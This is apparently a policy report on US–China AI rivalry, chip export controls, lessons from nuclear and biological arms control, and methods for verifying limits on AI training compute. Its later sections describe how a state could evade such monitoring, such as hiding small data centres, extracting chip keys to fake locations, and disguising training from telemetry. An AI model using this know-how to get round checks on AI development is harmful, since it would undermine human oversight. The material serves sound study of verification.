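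The PLA also benefits from American research. Baptista (2026) reported in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese researchers had used OpenAI and Anthropic models to train AI for defence work. A stronger American model can therefore help a rival catch up even if its maker never sells to that rival.

This evidence does not show whether the American or the Chinese military is ahead in AI. The Pentagon publishes how many people use its AI portal, and the PLA publishes some of what it wants to buy, but neither disclosure shows how well AI works in combat. Probasco and colleagues reasonably warn that leading in frontier models does not guarantee that the American military will use AI better.

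### Russia and the drone war

Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but Russian laboratories have not come close to the frontier. Russia's military AI matters mainly because of the war in Ukraine, where both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Jamming gives engineers a strong reason to build drones that can finish an attack without a pilot. In the simplest version, a pilot picks a target on a screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last few hundred metres even if the link fails.

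Ukraine's military intelligence reported in 2025 that a Russian attack drone called the V2U could search for and choose targets by itself, using a small Nvidia computer on a Chinese-made board. The claim is uncertain because Ukraine is at war with Russia, and wreckage is better evidence of a drone's parts than of how often it attacked without a pilot. Even if the report is right, such a drone needs only a small image-recognition model, so limits on frontier models and export controls on data-centre chips would do little to stop it.

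Autonomy is also only one way to counter jamming. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both fly drones controlled through a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't disrupt, so the pilot stays in control. The Department of Defense says the PLA is studying how both sides use AI and drones. Methods that work in Ukraine may therefore spread to China whether or not Russia has a strong AI industry.

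### Chips: a limit that one side imposes on the other

Washington influences Chinese AI most directly through chips. American companies design most of the best ones, and training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them. The Biden administration began restricting sales to China in October 2022 and defended the policy on military grounds, arguing that advanced chips could help China guide hypersonic missiles, run surveillance systems and break American codes, as The Boston Globe's *US tightens China’s access to advanced chips for artificial intelligence* (2023) reported.

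The first rules covered only chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so companies could comply by selling China chips with slower connections. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the government closed this gap in 2023 by dropping connection speed as a test and measuring "performance density", which relates a chip's computing power to its size. Later rules also applied to Chinese buyers in other countries.

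| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China |
| October 2023 | New performance test, and licences for dozens of other countries |
| January 2025 | Caps on computing power for most of the world, never enforced |
| November 2026 | Licences for large-scale renting by Chinese companies abroad |

Chinese companies can still buy some good chips. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said in November 2026 that the best chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, which he called the company's second-tier chip. He said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, and that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. He has an interest in saying that the controls work, but the Department of Defense also judged that China was behind the West in the most advanced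 AI chips through 2024.

Renting chips abroad had become a large gap in the export controls, because a Chinese company could train a model in Malaysia on chips it could not legally import. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. A former OpenAI researcher also claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had trained their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow them to buy.

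On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. According to the law firm Katten's briefing *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the limit applies across linked sites, and suppliers must find out who the end customers are. A licence is also required to supply advanced chips to five countries with a high risk of smuggling, including Singapore and Malaysia, with an exception for American companies that report on the chips. The rule covers Russian companies too.

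The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Each can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. At 40% of that speed, 750 chips would take about five months to perform the 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch estimates were used to train DeepSeek-V3.2. They would take about seven years to reach Epoch's more speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power to train a good model slowly, but not one on the scale of the leading American models. It might also rent chips at several unlinked sites, staying below the threshold at each, though training a single model is much harder when the chips are not closely connected.

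Export controls resemble a limit on AI development that one country imposes on another. A treaty limiting compute would need China's consent, and China would want the United States to accept the same limit. Export controls let the United States try to slow China without its consent and without slowing itself. But China has made no commitment to comply with the controls and has strong reasons to evade them.

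### Do the controls buy time or harden the rivalry?

Supporters say the controls delay China. If China cannot get enough chips, its laboratories must train smaller models or wait, and its army gets new tools later. A Biden official defending the January 2025 rule told reporters that "every minute counts" (Carvajal and Liu, 2025, *Biden unveils last round of AI chip curbs aimed at China, Russia*). Even a few months' delay would give defenders more time to repair their software. Probasco and colleagues add that the PLA has asked for Nvidia and AMD chips and for DeepSeek models trained on American hardware, so looser controls would probably help it.

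The controls give the United States time and protect its lead, but they do not make it any more careful, because Trump does not treat that lead as room for caution.

The controls also restrain China less than the shortage of chips might suggest. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index less than six months after GPT-5 came out. Its training used an estimated one-eleventh of the compute. A follower can use newer methods and train its models on stronger models' answers, so it may not need as many chips as the leader did. It still needs large numbers of chips to overtake the leader or serve millions of users.

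Critics argue that the controls harden the rivalry. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned in 2023 that broad controls would push foreign customers towards other suppliers. Nvidia called the 2025 rule "unprecedented and misguided" and said it risked "squandering America's hard-won technological advantage", as Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported. Both had a commercial interest, since some chipmakers earned up to a third of their revenue in China. But the small number of H200 orders supports their point, because it suggests that Chinese buyers want to avoid depending on an American supplier even when they can get a licence.

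The Department of Defense reports that Chinese leaders believe both American parties want to contain China, and that they condemned the controls as an attempt to suppress its development. China's industrial plans gave domestic chips priority long before 2022, but the controls made the case for self-sufficiency harder to dispute inside the country.

Both arguments can be right over different periods. The controls probably slow China now, but once Chinese companies can make good chips in large numbers, Washington will have less to restrict and less to offer in a negotiation. Trump might trade looser controls for a shared limit. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) notes that he often threatens or punishes China over technology before meeting its leaders, and the November rule came out as he left to see Xi. But Bessent promised after the meeting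 to keep the chip restrictions.

### The dispute over the word "race"

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the military competition in AI was not an arms race. Political scientists normally use that term for rivals that build up their forces or military spending unusually fast in response to each other, and military spending on AI was then too small to qualify. He also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile. He still saw serious danger in the competition, because militaries that believe they are racing may cut testing short or let combat become too fast for people to control.

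His argument about spending has become less secure. If Congress approved the Pentagon's stalled request for drones and autonomous warfare, US spending would look much more like a traditional arms race. China's announced defence budget has nearly doubled since 2013, growing by about 6% a year. But that growth began well before the current excitement about AI, and the published figures don't show how much of the money goes to AI.

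Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has concentrated on the effects of talking about a race. He and Stephen Cave warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that such talk could be harmful even if no race existed, because it could discourage cooperation and persuade governments to start one. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world. American officials and companies had nevertheless used the idea of such an effort to argue against regulation.

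China's published policy gives his view some support. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for spreading AI through industry, science and public services, including 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It sets no date for general AI, meaning systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do. A government might choose this path for a reason the political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology through the economy than from inventing it first.

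Those who disagree point to Chinese companies, such as Alibaba, that openly aim for general AI or superintelligence. A secret state programme would also not appear in a published plan. Beijing may favour applications partly because it lacks chips for the largest models, and could change course if it had more. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that China trails the United States but is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. He thinks this complicates any talks on cooperation.

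These positions conflict less than they seem to, because McGuire is describing how close the competitors are and Ó hÉigeartaigh is describing what the Chinese government is trying to do. Chinese companies can be close behind the best American models even if their government has no plan to win a race to superintelligence. The evidence for close commercial competition in models is stronger than the evidence for a government race to general AI.

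How much the United States would lose by slowing down depends partly on China's aims and on how much Chinese laboratories rely on American work. If they could keep their pace without it, a pause of four to seven months might erase the American lead in models. If they depend heavily on copying American methods and learning from American models, a pause would slow them too. Nobody has measured how much of their progress is independent, but anyone who claims that a pause would give China the lead assumes that most of it is.

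### The missile gap

The missile race of the late 1950s shows how a build-up can outlast the mistake behind it. The United States rushed to catch up with a Soviet lead that did not exist. American intelligence analysts expected the Soviet Union to have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, but they had little direct evidence because spy planes could photograph only part of the country. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy argued for much lower ones. John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

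Satellite photographs soon proved the estimates wrong. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and even that was too high. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had already told reporters in February that there was no gap. Yet the new administration increased production of missiles and missile submarines, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By then Congress and the Air Force supported the programme for reasons that did not depend on the old estimate. The Soviet Union built up its own forces in turn and had more intercontinental missiles than the United States by about 1970.

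The comparison with AI is imperfect because American officials now claim to be ahead, whereas in 1960 many thought they were behind. Their estimates of the lead vary widely. Misjudging China's aims could matter more than misjudging its models, because test scores can't show whether Beijing wants to win a race or only to avoid losing one. If American leaders overestimate China's ambition, the resulting data centres, contracts and military programmes will already have supporters by the time better evidence arrives.

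## When rivals can agree to limit a military technology

In 1972, after the missile build-up of the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first SALT agreement, which capped their long-range missiles. A similar proposal had failed in 1964 because the Americans wanted inspectors at Soviet missile and space-launch sites, and the Soviets refused. By 1972 the Americans could count Soviet missiles by satellite, so neither country had to let inspectors in.

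### Enough inspection, but not too much

Rivals rarely agree to limit arms, even when both would be better off with an agreement. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the usual explanation, each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors go wherever they like.

States refuse inspections because inspectors see more than they came to check. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. An agreement therefore needs inspections that are thorough enough to deter cheating but don't reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned to attack or to arm. This tension is called the transparency–security trade-off.

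Suppose one side will sign only if inspections would catch at least 80% of violations, and the other, to protect its secrets, will accept only inspections that would catch 60% or fewer. They cannot reach an agreement even if both want one. An inspection method that exposes fewer secrets might raise the second side's limit to 90%, and both could then accept inspections that would catch between 80% and 90% of violations.

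This problem contributed to the US invasion of Iraq in 2003. Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that he did this to protect himself. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA, which was trying to overthrow him, had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman cite research that found no evidence for an older explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to think he was still armed.

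### How likely must detection be?

Inspections can deter cheating without being certain to catch it. Suppose that, compared with keeping the agreement, a state gains G from an undetected violation and loses L if its rival detects it. If the chance of detection is p, the state's expected gain from cheating is (1 − p)G − pL, which is negative when p is greater than G/(G + L).

| Gain if undetected (G) | Loss if detected (L) | Chance of detection needed |
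|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | more than 50% |
| 10 | 5 | more than 67% |
| 100 | 10 | more than 91% |
| 1,000 | 10 | more than 99% |

A government that believes "whoever wins AI wins" will see G as enormous, because the prize is lasting dominance. It may also see L as close to zero, since a state that has already won has little to fear from sanctions. If L is zero, the formula requires detection to be certain, so such a government has a reason to reject almost any agreement, however good the inspectors are.

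Detection also has to come in time to prevent a breakout, in which a state leaves or violates an agreement and gains an advantage before others can respond. A violation that inspectors find only after the state has gained that advantage counts as undetected for this purpose.

The loss, L, depends on whether anyone punishes the cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement, and that it keeps complying long after its opponents have stopped. If rivals expect this, better inspection will not deter them much.

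Agreement is possible even when the stakes are high. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if perfect inspection exposed no other secrets, rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The honest side would see a violation at once and could respond as it would in an open race, so signing would leave it no worse off. In their model, a large prize prevents agreement only when the inspections it requires would expose too many other secrets.

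Fear of a disaster can also lower the required chance of detection. Suppose an undetected AI programme has a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 100 and a 50% chance of causing a disaster that means a loss of 80 for the cheat. The average gain is then 50 − 40 = 10. With L at 10, the required chance of detection falls from 91% to 50%. Nobody can measure these values for AI, but the example shows why two governments can disagree about whether the same inspection system is good enough.

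### Telling weapons from civilian products

Almost every military technology has some civilian use, so being dual-use cannot by itself explain why states limit some technologies and not others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) looked at 24 weapons technologies and found that two properties matter. The first is how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one. If they look alike, inspectors must look more closely. The second is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If a technology is widely used, inspectors who check one use can learn about many others.

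| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since about 1970 | Possible with limited inspection: warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Possible with intrusive inspection: nuclear material, chemical weapons | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since about 1970 |

Nuclear technology shows why both properties matter. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need to go inside. But nuclear plants are few and isolated, and a visit reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they raised no wider security objection.

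Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the "dead zone" because any sign that a system is for military use is probably hidden in its code, and the same technology is spreading through both the armed forces and the economy. Claude, for example, has users in both.

Vaynman and Volpe's forecast for AI is an extrapolation, however, because their 24 technologies are weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, which include much of military AI. They expected most of those technologies to fall in the dead zone too, but thought states had little to gain from limiting them.

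The forecast also applies better to a ban on military AI than to a limit on AI development. An inspector enforcing the ban must tell military systems from civilian ones. A development limit could cover every training run above a certain size, whoever paid for it, so the inspector would not need to know its purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention an older version of this idea. Between the world wars, the great powers could have made mechanised armies easier to control by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but the economic cost would probably have been too high. A development limit has the same drawback, because it is easier to check only if it also restricts commercial products.

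For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, which amounts to a use limit. States can often see what a rival does with a technology even when they cannot see what it has built, but they can respond only after the harm is done. A late response may be tolerable after a cyberattack on a power station, because engineers can repair the station. It is inadequate for a loss of control over AI, because people might be unable to undo the harm.

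### Two treaties without inspectors

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of battleships and aircraft carriers, the size of their guns, and the total tonnage of each type that five powers, including the United States, Britain and Japan, could keep. The treaty had no inspectors and didn't need them, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British navy expected to hear of a new one before long from spies or the press. A country could secretly exceed the limits by a small amount, but a violation large enough to matter would have been easy to spot.

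The Washington Naval Treaty largely stopped the race in big warships until the mid-1930s, when Japan withdrew. The powers spent less on those ships but kept arming in other ways. A limit on training compute might similarly push laboratories to put more effort into better algorithms.

The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. A factory that made airliners could quickly switch to making bombers, so each side would have needed inspectors inside the other's industry. Britain refused inspections, mainly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. France relied on a British promise of protection, and inspections would have shown that Britain could do little to keep it.

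The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It allows work on dangerous germs for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines, and it has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and helped to administer it, but secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed much of the programme to Britain, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged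 it in 1992.

The Biological Weapons Convention did little to deter the Soviet Union, because the chance of detection was low and the likely punishment was mild. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because officials saw little military use for them when the country already had nuclear weapons. A state that expects to gain little from cheating may comply even when nobody can check, but its rival still cannot know that it is complying.

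Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. American officials said the inspections would not catch cheats and would risk exposing the secrets of drug companies and biological defence laboratories. If they were right, the draft failed both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements.

### Two treaties with inspectors

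Intermediate-range missiles were harder to monitor than the missiles SALT covered because they were smaller and travelled on launchers that could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union feared that the Americans would use them to study its other weapons. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive US factories.

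In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, negotiators designed narrower inspections. The United States proposed to watch a single missile factory with a sensor that would identify banned missiles as they left without revealing the design of the others. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under the same treaty measured the neutrons coming from warheads to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the Americans judged the inspections good enough. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were resisting inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

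The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. Inspections ended in 2001, after which each side relied on its own intelligence. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

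*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) tentatively concludes that American monitoring of the INF Treaty was adequate. If so, the weak point was the response to what monitoring found, since the United States withdrew five years after accusing Russia of a violation, and Russia kept the missile. This gives some support to the complaint that Washington is slow to act on violations.

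New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. They exchanged data on their forces, watched each other by satellite and carried out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing how they were made. Baker found no accusations of serious secret cheating under New START.

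Good inspection methods can make an agreement possible, but they cannot keep it in force once a government no longer wants it. New START left out shorter-range nuclear weapons and some of Russia's newer ones. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that some American experts wanted a shorter extension, and only if Russia negotiated in good faith on further limits, including limits on these weapons. President Joe Biden instead extended the treaty in 2021 for five years, the longest its terms allowed. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, Russia refused to resume them in 2022, and in 2023 it suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026. The leaders of the United States, Russia and China discussed nuclear weapons in November but announced no new limits, as Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear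 Arms Control*.

### What carries over to AI

Baker compares nuclear inspections with checks on the training of large models, which takes thousands of specialised chips. Both require inspectors to track dual-use items across a whole country, deal with companies as well as governments, and protect secrets from well-funded spies. States have already accepted a good deal of exposure over their nuclear activities. Nearly all disclose where their nuclear power facilities are, and the two superpowers told each other where their missile bases were. By Baker's rough calculations, inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

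His optimism depends on two things he calls "tall orders". Engineers must find affordable ways to check what chips have done without exposing the models or data on them, and governments must set up an incomplete inspection system that they can strengthen later. His argument also depends on dangerous models continuing to need large numbers of specialised chips. If ordinary computers became sufficient, inspectors would have far more places to check.

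Other lessons from nuclear arms control are harder to apply to AI. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, point out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check. No test of a model's inner workings would yet convince experts on both sides that the model is safe. A limit on chips or FLOP is therefore more like a missile limit than a limit on a model's capabilities would be. But a compute limit controls danger only indirectly, since better methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute.

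Models are also easy to copy. The United States and the Soviet Union could confirm that a missile was gone by destroying it in front of inspectors, but deleting one copy of a model does not show that no others exist. A limit is therefore easier to check before training than after it. Rivals would also have less time to notice a violation. A battleship took years to build, while a data centre could switch from permitted work to a forbidden training run much faster.

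Diplomacy may be too slow to keep up with AI. The INF Treaty took about seven years from the first talks to signature. If negotiations on AI had begun when OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and taken as long, governments would have signed a treaty in 2026, after the technology had changed greatly. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, and that governments could start by sharing information to build confidence.

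More hopeful researchers usually have narrower limits in mind. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), think a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that states might limit particular uses. They say success depends on how much military value states would give up, how horrible the weapon seems, and whether a limit is practical. Matthijs Maas, in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), argues from nuclear history that shared norms can slow a weapon's spread and that organised groups of experts can help start negotiations. He also warns that complex military systems will have accidents even if a human is nominally in control. This is a reason to doubt that limits on use are enough, but it doesn't make limits on development any easier to check.

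### Did the tools or the political will come first?

Optimists reply that governments often developed inspection methods after deciding they wanted an agreement. In the INF talks, for example, the narrower inspections came only in the second round, when both sides had become more interested in a deal. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) explores this pattern and, according to New Books Network, argues that domestic upheaval such as a change of leader can make arms control possible.

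Nuclear inspections developed in a similar way. The first international system covered only research reactors, and governments would then have rejected unannounced visits as violating their sovereignty. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had come close to building a bomb, partly in buildings next to the ones they had been visiting. Dozens of states then agreed to let inspectors look for secret sites as well as check declared ones. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that a serious AI crisis could lead rivals to cooperate quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did.

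Luck and unrelated engineering had solved much of the verification problem before the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began. The superpowers had already developed satellites to spy on each other. Vaynman and Volpe add that by then military missiles sat in underground silos and no longer looked like the rockets that launched spacecraft.

Attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons give even less reason for optimism. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989, although the last attempt overlapped with the INF Treaty on missiles, when both were willing to make deals. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators even asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. Inspections might have settled such questions, but the Americans thought they would reveal too much about their military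 satellites. Political will may also have been weaker than it was for missiles, since President Ronald Reagan wanted to build missile defences in space. Even so, the case suggests that two governments can agree to limit one weapon and verify those limits, yet find no way to verify limits on another.

To check compliance with an AI agreement, governments could quickly set up whistleblower protections and interviews with laboratory staff, and could use their spies, Baker and colleagues think. But they expect that a determined state could get around technical checks on chips until engineers have made substantial progress. A crisis may leave little time for that work, so governments that wait for one before paying for it may have to negotiate without those checks.

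## How limits on AI development could be verified

Most proposals for limiting AI development limit the compute used to train models, because copies of a finished model are hard to trace. A large training run needs chips that inspectors can count, buildings they can photograph and electricity they can meter.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the original scheme. Software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. The developer would keep enough records to prove to inspectors how it had produced those weights. Governments would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly gather a large number. The scheme would not apply to ordinary computers, and it aims to keep models and data confidential. Later proposals mostly change or add to these parts.

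### How many chips a training run takes

In 2023 the Biden administration ordered companies to report any training run above 10^26 operations, a requirement that ended in January 2025. In training, a chip such as Nvidia's H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a run of 10^26 operations would take one chip about 2.9 million days. A laboratory that wants to finish in 100 days needs about 29,000 chips.

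Most AI models are trained on chips called GPUs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100 GPUs draw about 10 megawatts. At that rate, the run would need about 29 megawatts.

Better algorithms reduce these numbers. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a laboratory can reach the same capability two years later with a ninth of the compute. If they become six times as efficient each year, it needs only a thirty-sixth.

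| | Compute for the same capability | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 29 megawatts |
| In two years, at three times a year | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 3 megawatts |
| In two years, at six times a year | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 800 | 0.8 megawatts |

Faster chips would lower the counts further. After two years, a ceiling fixed at 10^26 FLOP would still stop the largest runs, but would no longer stop the model it was meant to prevent. Eight hundred chips is close to the number a Chinese company may rent abroad without a licence under the American rule of November 2026.

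Negotiators could schedule reductions in the ceiling on training compute, but a lower ceiling would apply to more developers. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set ceilings from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At 10^24, a developer with about 290 chips could exceed the ceiling in 100 days, so inspectors might have to monitor universities and small companies as well as the largest laboratories.

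Governments could instead restrict the research that makes algorithms more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how they could check compliance. Few people can do frontier research today, and they need compute to test their ideas, so inspectors would have a limited number of people and computers to monitor. If AI systems take over much of the research, as the paper predicts, inspectors will learn less from monitoring people.

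*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two countries stop advancing the frontier while the amount of available compute keeps growing. A country that cheats then needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier in secret, which leaves the other less time to respond. Cooperation lasts only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. If both countries do matching safety research and can verify it, cooperation lasts until about month 25, or about month 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These figures depend on how Gan calibrated the model, but cheaper monitoring would plausibly prolong a pause, which makes it valuable even to governments that have no agreement yet.

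### Declared chips and hidden chips

Inspectors have to confirm that declared chips are doing what their owner says, and that nobody is doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues divide the problem this way and point out that anyone cheating will target the weakest check. Perfect monitoring of declared sites therefore achieves little if a country can hide another site of the same size.

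| Method | What it can detect | Readiness in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and chip registries | Missing or unregistered chips | Could start now for new chips | Many existing chips have no known owner |
| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared sites | In use | Small sites look ordinary |
| Inspections | False chip counts, removed chips | Could start now | Need the host's consent, and don't show what chips compute |
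| Features built into chips | A chip's location and type of work | Some exist, but not secure against a state | Require trust in the chip and its maker |
| Devices attached to chips or cables | Training disguised as other work | Laboratory tests and simulations | Nobody has tested them at full scale |
| Re-running samples of declared work | False records | Designed | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
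| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Could start now | Depend on people talking |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | In use | Evidence is hard to share or confirm |

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of factories.

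The chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. The run in the worked example needs less than 3% of those million chips.

A registry must also show that a chip is still where its owner says it is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a check in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Nobody has to visit the chip, and its owner reveals only its rough location. The method is new to export enforcement, which the paper describes as a good place to test tools that a later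 agreement might need.

The weak point in tracking chips is the secret key with which a chip proves its identity. Someone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey of verification methods. Scher and Thiergart still prefer tracking chips to looking for buildings, partly because data centres in different places can increasingly train one model together, so no single site has to be large.

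Satellites can find a high-power data centre by its cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt data centre may cover only 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers that are unusually large for a building that size. One program for sorting satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling units on a one-megawatt data centre look like those on a hospital or hotel, and a 0.1-megawatt data centre fits in a shipping container.

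Electricity records, like satellite images, reveal large sites more easily than small ones. A 10-megawatt load that stays steady day and night is unusual, although some factories and cryptocurrency mines have one too. Millions of ordinary businesses each draw about 0.1 megawatts, so a site that size wouldn't stand out. In the worked example, satellites and power records would probably reveal today's 29-megawatt site but miss the 3-megawatt and 0.8-megawatt sites that could do the same job two years from now.

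All this applies to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state conceals its work, inspectors cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The 29,000 chips in the example fall within that range. Their estimate of what satellites can find rests on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. They also note that if governments track all new chips, they need to find the hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins.

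### What known chips are doing

Governments could begin inspections immediately. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart argue that this kind of access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. But inspectors cannot tell by looking at chips whether they are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

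Inspectors could make large training runs impractical. In training, chips must constantly exchange large updates to the model, while chips that serve customers send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest wiring chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything outside. The groups could serve customers but could not efficiently work together on one large training run. This probably requires only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code. Better methods for training over slow links would make this approach less effective.

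If inspectors still had doubts about some chips, the operator could switch them off, and inspectors could check that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the fallback for any monitoring method that fails. Switching chips off is reliable but expensive, because idle chips earn nothing.

Chips already record their own power use, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine such readings, taken once a second, to distinguish training from other work. They correctly classified 98.2% of 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the disguised workloads that were hardest to classify. The method also misclassified about 3% of other work as training. At that rate, a single check of 10,000 chips doing other work would wrongly flag about 300 of them.

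The readings may be false, because the operator controls the software that reports them. Rahman and Tajdari's method therefore works against a dishonest operator only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering. This is less of a problem for a cloud company checking on its customers, because the customers don't control the hardware.

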